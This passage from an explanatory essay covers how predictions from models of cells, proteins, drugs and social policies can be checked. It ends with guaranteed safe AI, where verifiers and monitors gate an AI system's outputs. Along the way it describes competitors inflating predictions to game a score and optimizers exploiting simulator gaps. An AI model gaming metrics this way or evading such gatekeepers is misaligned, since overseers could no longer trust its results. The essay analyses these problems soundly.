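In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with simple formulas. Five were *foundation models*, large models first trained on general data, in this case from huge numbers of cells.

The main test used an experiment in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The researchers compared them with a formula that adds the separate effects:

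level with A and B raised = level with A raised + level with B raised − normal level.

If another gene's activity is normally 5 on a logarithmic scale, 6 when A is raised and 7 when B is raised, the formula predicts 8 when both are raised. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula, which used no data on pairs.

The formula cannot predict *interactions*, in which two genes together do more or less than the sum of their separate effects. None of the deep models identified interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change, even though this is where they should have had an advantage over the formula. The models rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and correct predictions of this kind were even rarer.

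Some of the models could also predict the effects of altering genes that were not altered in the training data, but none consistently beat a simple linear model or the average of all the training experiments. The best results came from a linear model trained on experiments on a different type of cell. Data on how cells respond to changes therefore helped much more in predicting the effects of altering these genes than data on undisturbed cells did.

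Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple method beat the leading deep models. *Systema* tested three established methods on ten datasets and found that averages did about as well. An average can do well if many different changes affect cells in similar ways, but it doesn't show a biologist what is special about one gene.

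Some later studies used measures on which foundation models do better. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, therefore says that "the jury is still out" and advises researchers to choose measures that suit the intended use.

### What happened when teams competed on a score?

The Arc Institute, a research organization, has run two public competitions for predicting how cells respond to changes. In 2025, teams predicted how human embryonic stem cells respond when biologists reduce the activity of particular genes. The organizers could compare the predictions with measurements from about 300,000 cells, but they still had to choose a formula for scoring them.

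One part of the score tested whether a prediction was closer to the true effect of the right gene than to the effects of others. A simplified case with two altered genes, A and B, shows how exaggeration can improve this score. The distances are the sums of the differences in the two columns of effects:

| | Effect on gene 1 | Effect on gene 2 | Distance from true A | Distance from true B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
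| True effect of A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| True effect of B | 1 | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| Prediction for A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Same prediction × 100 | 50 | 10 | 54 | 60 |

The original prediction is closer to B than to A, so it counts as wrong. When it is multiplied by 100, it is closer to A than to B and counts as right, although its error is ten times as large.

The score also included average error, which should have discouraged exaggeration. But almost every model had a larger average error than a baseline that predicts the average, and the organizers gave no extra penalty for doing worse than the baseline. The top teams could therefore ignore average error and concentrate on the rest. According to the Arc Institute, they still needed real biological information to identify which genes would change.

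*Virtual cell challenge*, by the participant lcmchris, recounts that a coding mistake also made one score ignore whether a gene's activity went up or down until the organizers corrected it. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how the company led the competition for a while with a type of model that dates from 1970. The company finished 15th.

For 2026, the organizers combined six measures because a narrow score "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology" (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). They also made the task harder by requiring teams to predict responses in cell types for which they had only measurements of undisturbed cells.

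Public data from other cells already covered at least 298 of the 300 genes in the final test, so the hard part was applying those data to new cells. DeepTech深科技 reports that the top five teams all started with results from real experiments on other cells and adjusted them. The winner, the sequencing company Illumina (2026), credits its new algorithm and a collection of experiments on more than 200 cell types. Two independent researchers came second using only public data.

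The organizers' analysis of the leading models, which used a preliminary set of cells, found two consistent errors:

| | Measured | Predicted by leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of one gene's effects in different types of cell | 0.55 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| Genes that change significantly when one gene is reduced | 22 to 44 | about 122 to 136 for one team, about 500 for Illumina |

The models' predictions for different cells were too alike. That is a serious weakness for drug development, because a cancer drug should ideally harm tumour cells and spare healthy ones. A model that predicts the same response in both cannot find that difference. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said that models do not yet add much to a real measurement from another type of cell.

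### How well do newly designed proteins work?

Protein design has been much more successful. A *binder* is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, for example to block it. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports that 29 of 35 newly designed small proteins (82.9%) were binders for PD-L1, a protein that helps some tumours evade the immune system. For another target, IFNAR2, the researchers designed nanobodies, which are small proteins modelled on antibodies. Four of the nine that cells could produce in sufficient quantity bound to the target. The researchers did not improve either set of proteins through further laboratory rounds before counting the successes.

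The nanobody figure excludes designs that cells could not produce well, so the success rate across all proposed designs would be lower. Results also vary by target, and PD-L1 is well studied.

Binders do not have to resemble natural proteins. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) describes earlier work in which researchers started with random sequences, which match any given natural protein at only about one position in 20. They changed the sequences step by step to raise the confidence of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape. This produced a wide variety of shapes, and the researchers then used another model to write new sequences for them. The second step helps guard against model exploitation, because the final sequence is no longer the one tuned to AlphaFold.

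Researchers also use AlphaFold to filter designed proteins. They predict how each protein would bind to its target and discard designs for which the prediction is uncertain. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that one such filter raised the success rate 8- to 30-fold compared with an earlier method based on energy calculations.

The filters are useful but far from exact. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) checked a common confidence threshold against 200 laboratory results. The threshold accepted 94.1% of the real binders. The average of its accuracy on binders and its accuracy on non-binders was 80.0%, so it also accepted about 34% of the non-binders. If 100 of 10,000 designs bind, the filter would keep about 94 of them along with about 3,400 non-binders, so only 2.7% of the accepted designs would bind. For 83% of the accepted designs to bind with this filter alone, about 64% of the designs would have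 to bind before filtering.

Adding more filters does not always make it easier to identify binders. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) tested a published set of filters on 5,227 designs with known results and found that the full set separated binders from non-binders less accurately than any one of its thresholds alone. *ProtDBench* (2026) found that different prediction models often rate different designs as good, so keeping only the designs that several models rate as good quickly excludes many real binders.

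The predictions probably work as well as they do because binding depends largely on how two surfaces fit together. A new protein can have an unfamiliar overall sequence and still use kinds of contact found in thousands of known structures. A support constraint on whole sequences would exclude such a protein, but a constraint on local contacts might not.

Developers also don't need the filter to be right every time, because they can test a few dozen proteins in a laboratory before anyone uses them. They lost a little time and money on the six failed PD-L1 designs. But a binding test cannot show whether a protein would be a safe or effective medicine.

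### What can each stage of drug testing judge?

Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, has gone from an AI prediction to trials in patients. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs.

An AI platform called PandaOmics first looked for proteins that a drug might block. Its training data included patient measurements, scientific reports and trial results, according to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*. The researchers filtered the candidates for novelty, but considered only kinases, a class of proteins for which chemists had already made many drugs. They selected a kinase called TNIK. The restriction to kinases limited the search to a well-studied type of target, but still allowed a new link between a target and the disease.

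A second AI system generated molecules to fit TNIK. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the chosen molecule reduced scarring in animals, and that the project took about 18 months from finding the target to selecting the molecule. People then had to try it:

| Stage | What it can judge | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI prediction | Whether existing data link TNIK to the disease | Whether blocking TNIK helps |
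| Laboratory and animal tests | Whether the molecule blocks TNIK and reduces scarring in animals | Whether people respond in the same way |
| Phase 1 trial, 78 healthy people | Short-term safety, and how the body absorbs and removes the drug | Whether patients benefit |
| Phase 2a trial, 71 patients for 12 weeks | Short-term safety in patients, and early signs of benefit | Whether the benefit is real and lasts |
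| Larger, longer trials | Whether patients do better than with a placebo | Very rare or delayed harm |

*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the phase 2a trial divided patients equally between a placebo and three dosing schedules. The main measure of benefit was how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. According to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, this volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* notes that the improvement is larger than the smallest change doctors consider important, which is about 80 millilitres.

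With only about 18 patients in each group, chance could explain much of the 118.7-millilitre difference. If individual changes typically varied by 200 millilitres around their group's average, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference would run from about −12 to 249 millilitres, which includes zero.

Picking the best of several dosing schedules can also exaggerate the benefit. If the three schedules worked equally well, the best of the three results would overstate their true effect by about 40 millilitres on average. An optimizer that picks the design with the highest predicted value makes the same kind of error. But the best result here came from the largest single dose, where doctors might expect the strongest effect.

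The trial could also easily have missed uncommon harms. About 53 patients took the drug, and a side effect that occurs in one patient in 100 would have a 59% chance of appearing in none of them.

*The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* (October 2026) still treats the drug's benefit as unconfirmed. Larger trials could settle the question, and the result would not depend on whether the molecule resembles earlier drugs. But a trial takes months or years and puts participants at risk. Developers therefore start with a few people and expand only if the results are good, much as a trust region grows after successful tests. They can test only a handful of molecules this way, while an optimizer might propose millions.

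### How do new experiments enlarge the support?

Cheaper laboratory tests allow many more rounds. Suppose a company wants to improve an industrial enzyme with 100 residues and can test 1,000 variants per round. There are 1,900 ways to change one residue, about 1.8 million ways to change two and 1.1 billion ways to change three. The company trains a surrogate model on the first results, uses it to choose the next 1,000 variants within three changes of the best enzyme so far, and repeats. After ten rounds and 10,000 tests, the enzyme can differ from the original at up to 30 positions. A model trained only on the first round would have had to extrapolate to all of those changes at once.

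This approach can still miss a good enzyme. If four changes help only when all four are present, and any smaller combination ruins the enzyme, a search limited to three changes per round will not find that combination. Each round also improves only what the company measures, so an enzyme that works faster in a small test may break down sooner in a factory.

Researchers are widening the range of data for models of cells on a much larger scale. Tahoe Therapeutics, the Arc Institute and the research organization Biohub plan to collect data on more than 120 million cells, covering 225,000 combinations of drugs and patients. But more data will not remove every error. Many current methods detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell, which limits what a model can learn about gene activity, according to the company Cellular Intelligence.

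Between rounds, researchers need to know how far to trust the surrogate. *Conformal prediction* helps by using past errors to set a range around each new prediction. Suppose a model predicts the activity of 100 enzymes outside its training data. Ninety are of a common type, and the model is off by at most 0.5 for each. Ten are unusual, and its errors for them are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on up to 2.0. A range of ±0.5 contains the true value for 92 of the 100 enzymes.

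The ±0.5 range is much less reliable if an optimizer chooses which enzymes to test. The model gives some unusual enzymes very high scores, so suppose that 80% of the optimizer's proposals are unusual. The range would then contain the true value for only 36% of the proposals.

The correction is to weight each past error by

w = share of this type among the proposals / share of this type in the data.

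The weight is 0.8/0.1 = 8 for an unusual enzyme and 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, for a common one, so each unusual enzyme counts 36 times as much as a common one. With these weights, the range must widen to about ±1.8 to contain at least 90% of the true values. The full method widens the range a little more because there are only a few examples.

In practice, the optimizer's proposals also depend on the measurements that trained the model, so changing one measurement could change which enzymes it proposes. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) extends the method to account for this dependence, which also arises between successive laboratory rounds. The guarantee holds on average over repeated uses, so the range for a particular enzyme can still be wrong.

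If the data contained no unusual enzymes, the formula would divide by zero. Conformal prediction then couldn't give a useful range for them, and the company would have to make and test some first.

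## What can judge a new policy for a social system?

People often change their behaviour when a government or company adopts a new rule, which makes the effects of the rule hard to predict from past data. Enzymes don't pose this problem, because training a model to predict an enzyme's activity does not change how the enzyme behaves.

Nobody can also rerun an episode without the policy to see what would have changed. A biologist testing a drug can grow a second dish of cells without it and compare the two. If a government cuts taxes in a recession and unemployment falls, there is no such comparison for the same country in the same year, and unemployment might have fallen anyway.

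People also disagree about what counts as success. Suppose a society has three households, and its government is choosing between two tax schedules that lead to these incomes:

| | Household 1 | Household 2 | Household 3 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A | 20 | 40 | 90 | 150 | 20 |
| Schedule B | 30 | 45 | 65 | 140 | 30 |

Schedule A is better if the total matters most, and B is better if the poorest household matters most. A *social welfare function* is a formula that turns everyone's situation into one score. A program can apply any such formula exactly, but people have to choose the formula, and here their choice decides which schedule scores higher.

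### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticized the way economists used models to compare policies. They fitted equations to past data, changed the policy in the equations and calculated the result. In his notation, the next state of the economy is

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where yₜ is the current state, xₜ includes the government's policy, εₜ stands for random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from the data. The method assumes that θ stays the same when the policy changes. But θ reflects people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do.

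Household spending, one of Lucas's own topics, illustrates the problem. Suppose that interest rates are zero and that households spend any extra money they expect evenly over the next 20 years. The government has occasionally sent each household a one-off rebate of $1,000, and each time the household has spent $50 more that year. An economist concludes that households spend 5% of a rebate in the year they receive it. This rule correctly predicts the effect of the next one-off rebate.

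Then the government promises to pay $1,000 every year. The rule predicts that each household will spend $50 more in the first year. But households now expect $20,000 over 20 years, so each spends $1,000 more, 20 times the prediction.

A support constraint on the size of the payment would not have prevented this error, because the economist's data contain many payments of exactly $1,000. The new element is the promise, which the data do not record.

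Lucas concluded that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can compare policies. He wrote that simulations with the leading models of his time could "in principle, provide no useful information" about what alternative policies would do. He also noted that forecasters rarely used data from before 1947 and kept adjusting their equations to correct for recent errors, which makes sense if the parameters θ drift.

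Households here spread the money they expect over 20 years. An economist who models that decision predicts both effects correctly, but she has to know the rule and what households expect. If they doubt that the promise will survive the next election, they will spend less than $1,000.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can also change behaviour when someone acts on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a mathematical theory of such cases. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of the data after people have responded to the model. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a case Z, its *performative risk* is the expected loss under D(θ):

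PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Ordinary machine learning searches for the best parameters θ on a fixed data distribution, but here changing θ also changes the cases the model will be applied to.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, but the same formula can describe a bank. Half of the bank's borrowers have a good credit record and half have a poor one. If the bank treated them all alike, 65% of those with a good record and 35% of the others would repay. But the bank charges more to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. For every four percentage points that the predicted repayment rate moves away from 50%, the actual rate moves one point in the same direction.

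The bank starts by predicting 65% for borrowers with a good record. Their repayment rate rises to 68.75%, so the bank retrains its model and predicts 68.75%, which raises the rate to about 69.7%. With further retraining, the predictions approach 70%, where they match the results. A model that predicts 70% is *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining it on the data it helped produce gives the same model again.

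Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles down in this way if

ε < γ/β.

The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data distribution can move per unit change in θ. The *strong convexity* γ sets a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The *smoothness* β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as θ or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the bank's case, the distance shrinks to a quarter each round, from 5 points to 1.25 and then to about 0.3.

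If people respond too strongly, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app sends every driver along the road that was faster yesterday. They all jam the main road, so the app sends them along the side road the next day and back to the main road the day after. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that sudden jumps in D(θ) are common when decision-makers act on whether a prediction crosses a threshold, such as a minimum credit score. In such cases there may be no stable model.

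A stable model need not be the best one either, as the bank's figures show:

| Predicted repayment (good record / poor record) | Actual repayment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 65% / 35% | 0.250 |
| 65% / 35% | 68.75% / 31.25% | 0.216 |
| 70% / 30% (stable) | 70% / 30% | 0.210 |
| 80% / 20% (lowest error) | 72.5% / 27.5% | 0.205 |

The last model has the lowest error even though its repayment rates are wrong, because its extreme predictions make borrowers' behaviour easier to predict. It also causes more defaults among borrowers with a poor record than any other model in the table, so it is the best only by the measure in the last column.

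Perdomo and colleagues show that, under further conditions, the stable model is close to the best one when people respond only weakly. Confirming that a model is the best is still much harder than confirming that it is stable. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bank can test for stability by retraining its model on the new data. To confirm that no other model is better, the bank would have to know how borrowers would respond to every alternative.

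The basic theory also assumes that people have no memory, so they respond to each model as if it were the first. In practice, a bank cannot return its customers to their original state before it tries another model.

### Simulated economies

A simulation can start again from the same point, so an optimizer can try thousands of policies on one population. In an early example, *The AI Economist* (2020), simulated workers learned how to do well under the current taxes, while a simulated government learned which rate to charge in each income bracket. Because the workers adapted to each new tax, the simulation included some of the changes in behaviour that Lucas had found missing.

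In simple economies where workers make a single decision, economists can derive the best tax from theory, and *The AI Economist* (2021) reports that its system found that tax. In more complex economies, the system did better than the tax schedules the researchers compared it with, even though workers learned to game its taxes.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that this ranking depends on the chosen social welfare function and holds only if people do not respond in ways the simulation leaves out. For example, if simulated workers cannot move abroad, a tax that would drive real workers out of the country looks harmless in the simulation. An optimizer could exploit that omission, as Sims's virtual creatures exploited faults in a physics simulator. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up, calls the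 work a proof of concept and does not endorse using its policies in the real world.

Later projects used language models. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) had one set policy in six macroeconomic simulators. At each turn, the model chose an action within fixed limits and received a reward based on what happened next. This tests a policy more strictly than asking whether it sounds sensible, but the reward is only as reliable as the simulators' assumptions about behaviour.

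In *LLM Economist* (2025), language models played citizens, such as an entrepreneur who dislikes redistribution, and periodically voted on who should set taxes. *LLM Economist* claims that voting mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules can evolve with the economy. But voting cannot show that the simulated citizens respond to an untried tax as real people would.

### Can language models predict how people respond?

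Researchers can test a model's predictions by comparing them with the results of real experiments. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants in the United States for *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to answer as a representative sample of Americans would, with and without each intervention, and used the difference between the two sets of answers as the predicted effect.

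The predictions correlated strongly with the 469 real effects. An earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for experiments still unpublished when the model's training data ended, so memory cannot explain the result. In a separate set of 15 very large studies, correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

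However, the economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation does not reveal this error. If three programmes raise savings by 1%, 2% and 3%, and a model predicts 2%, 4% and 6%, the correlation is perfect. A government could use the model to pick the best programme, but if a programme has to raise savings by at least 4% to be worth its cost, the government would wrongly approve two of them.

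Newer models predict the size of effects better. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomized experiments, and asked for numerical forecasts. She used only results that became public after each model's training data ended. The table shows the errors on 862 questions from 21 papers, in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome typically varies between people:

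| Forecast | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 |

If incomes have a standard deviation of $10,000, the model's median error is $530. For each forecast, the models also gave a range that was supposed to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, it did so between 75% and 83% of the time.

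These results are strong evidence that models can forecast experiments they have never seen. But an experiment can be missing from the training data and still resemble many that are in it. Vivalt also notes that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. Researchers designed these interventions before any model scored them, so the study does not test how well the forecasts would hold up for interventions chosen to exploit the model's errors.

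It is also risky to trust simulated people just because their answers look realistic. Suppose an information campaign raises support for a policy from 50% to 54%. A simulation that gives 50% before and after the campaign is close to the real answers but misses the effect. One that gives 60% and 64% gets the 4-point effect right, even though both levels are 10 points too high.

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) found this problem in a climate experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. They compared three small language models with simple statistical methods. The language models' errors were only 7% larger than the statistical methods' errors on individual answers, but about twice as large on the effects of interventions. Across countries, the realism of the answers and the accuracy of the estimated effects had a correlation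 of only 0.10.

Choosing the most realistic prompt increased the error on effects in eight of nine cases. The models did worst on people's actual environmental behavior, partly because they overstated how closely beliefs and actions are related. The correlation was 0.11 in the human data and reached 0.75 with one prompt. Li and Ji used older models to simulate individuals, while Vivalt asked stronger models for the effect directly, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

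Combinations of interventions are harder to simulate. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 repeat 154 psychology experiments, and it reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions between factors. A government that changes taxes, benefits and childcare together needs to know how those changes affect one another. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 picked the right outcome of published field experiments about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies about gender or conducted outside Western countries.

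### What do field trials miss?

In a field trial, researchers try a policy on real people and measure how they respond. They might randomly choose 100 of 200 villages to receive a cash payment and later compare the average incomes of the two groups. Because the villages were chosen at random, any differences between the groups that the payment didn't cause are due to chance, and their likely size is easy to calculate. Nobody can rerun the same period without the payment, so researchers use the other 100 villages to estimate what would have happened.

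A trial is therefore the closest thing to an evaluator for many social policies. It can test a policy unlike any tried before, but results from a few people may not hold for everyone.

Suppose a town has 10,000 job seekers and 5,000 vacancies. Researchers train 100 of the job seekers, and 70 of them find work. The other 9,900 people compete for the remaining 4,930 jobs, so about 50% of them find work, and the trial shows a gain of about 20 percentage points. If the town then trains everyone but the number of vacancies stays the same, 50% still find work and the gain disappears, because the trained group had taken jobs that others would have got. Such *spillovers* can also make a trial understate a benefit, as when a vaccine that stops people from spreading a disease also protects the unvaccinated comparison group.

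Some policies also take decades to show results. A preschool programme might aim to raise earnings at age 30, but few governments will wait that long. If researchers measure test scores at age six instead, they are again relying on a surrogate, because they need a model of how scores relate to later earnings and can only fit it to children who grew up under older policies.

A short trial can also test a different policy from the one the government intends to adopt. People who know their basic income will stop after three years have good reason to keep their jobs. They might decide differently if the payments were permanent, just as the households in the earlier example spent far more of a permanent rebate.

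A result from one place may not hold in another. Vivalt used an older collection of studies from developing countries to check how well earlier trials predict the next one. For 47 pairs of programme and outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, the median prediction error was 0.093 standard deviations and the mean was 0.170. Some of this error comes from chance variation within each trial.

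In a staged rollout, a government introduces a policy in a few regions, compares them with regions that are still waiting, and continues only if the results are good. Each stage adds data for the next, as repeated laboratory rounds do in biology. Later stages can reveal some effects that appear only at larger scale, and the government can stop before a mistake reaches everyone. But people in the waiting regions may react before the policy reaches them, for example by delaying a purchase until a subsidy arrives, and once the policy is everywhere, no regions are left for comparison. Some policies cannot be staged, such as a central bank's interest rate, which applies to everyone who uses the currency.

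Even a perfect trial would not settle disagreements about what counts as success. It could show that schedule B raises the lowest income by 10 and lowers the total by 10, but voters would still have to decide whether that is an improvement.

### Rules with provable properties

Some social rules need much less evidence, because their key properties follow from logic. In a *second-price auction*, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who values a painting at v can never do better than to bid exactly v. Let r be the highest bid from anyone else:

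- If she bids more than v, the result changes only when r lies between v and her bid. She then wins but pays more than the painting is worth to her.
- If she bids less than v, the result changes only when r lies between her bid and v. She then loses a painting she could have bought for less than it is worth to her.

This proof covers every possible painting and every set of rival bids, including bids from AI systems that have never taken part in an auction. A proof assistant could check it.

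The proof assumes that the bidder knows what the painting is worth to her, can pay, and cares only about the painting and its price. If everyone bids honestly, the painting goes to the person who values it most. Suppose three bidders value it at 100, 80 and 20. If they bid honestly, the first wins and pays 80. But if the first secretly pays the second to stay away, the price falls to 20. The rules cannot stop such a deal, and the proof does not show that bidders will avoid one.

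Procedures for assigning school places have similar guarantees. In *deferred acceptance*, each student applies to their favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until every student either has a place or has no schools left to try. No student then misses out on a school they prefer while someone with lower priority gets in, because they will already have applied there and been rejected only because the school was full of students with higher priority. Students also cannot get a better place by lying about their preferences.

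Other goals may conflict with these guarantees. Suppose three schools have one place each:

| Student | Order of preference | Place from deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | South, North, East | North |
| Ben | North, South, East | South |
| Cara | North, South, East | East |

North gives priority to Ana, then Cara, then Ben. South gives priority to Ben, then Ana, then Cara. Ana and Ben would both get their first choice if they swapped places, and Cara would still go to East. But Cara has priority over Ben at North, so she could object to the swap. A proof can show that the procedure respects priorities and that the swap does not, but parents may reasonably disagree about which result is fairer.

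The proofs also take the priorities and the schools as given. If a school favours children who live nearby, wealthier families may move closer to it, and house prices may rise. Whether children learn more under the new system depends on how families and teachers respond, so a city would still have to try it and measure the results.

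## Can partly checkable domains be made more checkable?

Many new designs, like a school-assignment procedure, can be divided into a part that can be checked by proof and a part that can be checked only with evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues build on this division in a proposal they call *guaranteed safe AI*.

### A proof relative to a world model

The proposal combines a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an AI system meets the specification if the world model is right. In the strongest version, the verifier produces a proof that covers every possible input. A weaker version proves an upper limit on the probability of harm. No output takes effect until the verifier approves it, so nobody has to understand how the AI system works inside.

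The verifier establishes a statement of the form

W ⟹ M(x),

where W is the world model and M(x) means, as before, that the output x meets the specification. A proof checker can confirm this statement for any x, but it cannot confirm W. If W is false, the proof is still valid and x may still do harm.

Suppose the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a system proved safe relative to the model will then stay safe with a probability of at least

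(1 − ε)ⁿ.

An insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes takes 288 steps a day and 105,120 a year. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the formula guarantees a 97% probability of safety for a day but only 0.003% for a year. The pump may be far safer than that, since a wrong prediction does not always cause harm, but the proof does not guarantee it. A 99% guarantee for a year would require an ε of about 1 in 10 million, which only data on the model's errors can justify.

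### The critics' case

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Its main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

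The essay also argues that the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI system that verifies, for any DNA sequence a customer orders, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Precisely predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Researchers have since simulated such a cell's full life cycle, but a human body has some 36 trillion cells, most far more complicated.

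Even a perfect model would need data about its starting point. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar objection, calling the biology required "wildly past the state of the art". The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

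Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but explicit assumptions can still be wrong. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because carrying out a plan requires predicting only that plan's consequences, while a guarantee has to cover every way things could go wrong.

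### Narrower claims, wider models and monitoring

One way to meet the objection is to make a narrower claim. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a reader who replied to the essay complains that it is directed against a much broader claim. Dalrymple and colleagues make both claims in their paper. A synthesizer that checks each order against a list of forbidden sequences needs no model of the human body, and the check is exact for any order. But the list contains only known dangers, so the synthesizer would still make a new pathogen.

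Another way is to model a range of possible outcomes and require all of them to be safe. Suppose a patient's glucose is 200 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and has to end up between 70 and 180, but nobody knows exactly how sensitive the patient is to insulin.

| One unit of insulin lowers glucose by | Largest dose that keeps every such patient at 70 or above | Result for the least sensitive patient |
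|---|---|---|
| 30 to 60 | 2.17 units | 135 |
| 30 to 120 | 1.08 units | 168 |
| 30 to 195 | 0.67 units | 180 |
| 30 to 260 | 0.50 units | 185 |

A wider range is more likely to include the real patient, but it leaves fewer doses that a verifier can accept. In the last row, no dose meets both limits. The farmer faced the same trade-off when she chose how much error to allow for in her line. For a new virus or a new tax system, a range that covers what people don't know may be so wide that no useful action passes.

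Monitoring can narrow the range again. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* describes an insulin controller that uses upper and lower bounds on the insulin still active in the body. It tightens or relaxes its dosing limits according to how far the patient departs from the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitors that hand control to a simpler backup system when the world model appears to be wrong. The backup is necessary because switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous. Developers can also approve a system for a limited period and then verify it again, which reduces n in the formula above.

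### What has the Safeguarded AI programme changed?

Dalrymple was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024. Its aim was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

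In late 2025, Dalrymple stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general-purpose models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved £18 million from that work to open-source tools for writing and checking formal models.

ARIA then cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, adds in the programme's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The plan lists medical-device controllers among possible later applications. The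 programme ends in 2027.

The programme's existing physical projects can still finish. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and begun working with companies on applications. But the programme now focuses mainly on software, where exact checks already work well. ARIA made the change because AI was progressing so quickly, not because an attempt to model the physical world had failed, so the change doesn't show whether the critics are right.

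### An insulin pump in three parts

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, so many wear a glucose sensor and a pump. Software called a controller reads the sensor every few minutes and sets the dose. Too much insulin can kill within hours. A new controller's safety depends on whether its code follows the dosing rule, whether the rule is safe for every patient covered by a mathematical model, and whether the model covers real patients.

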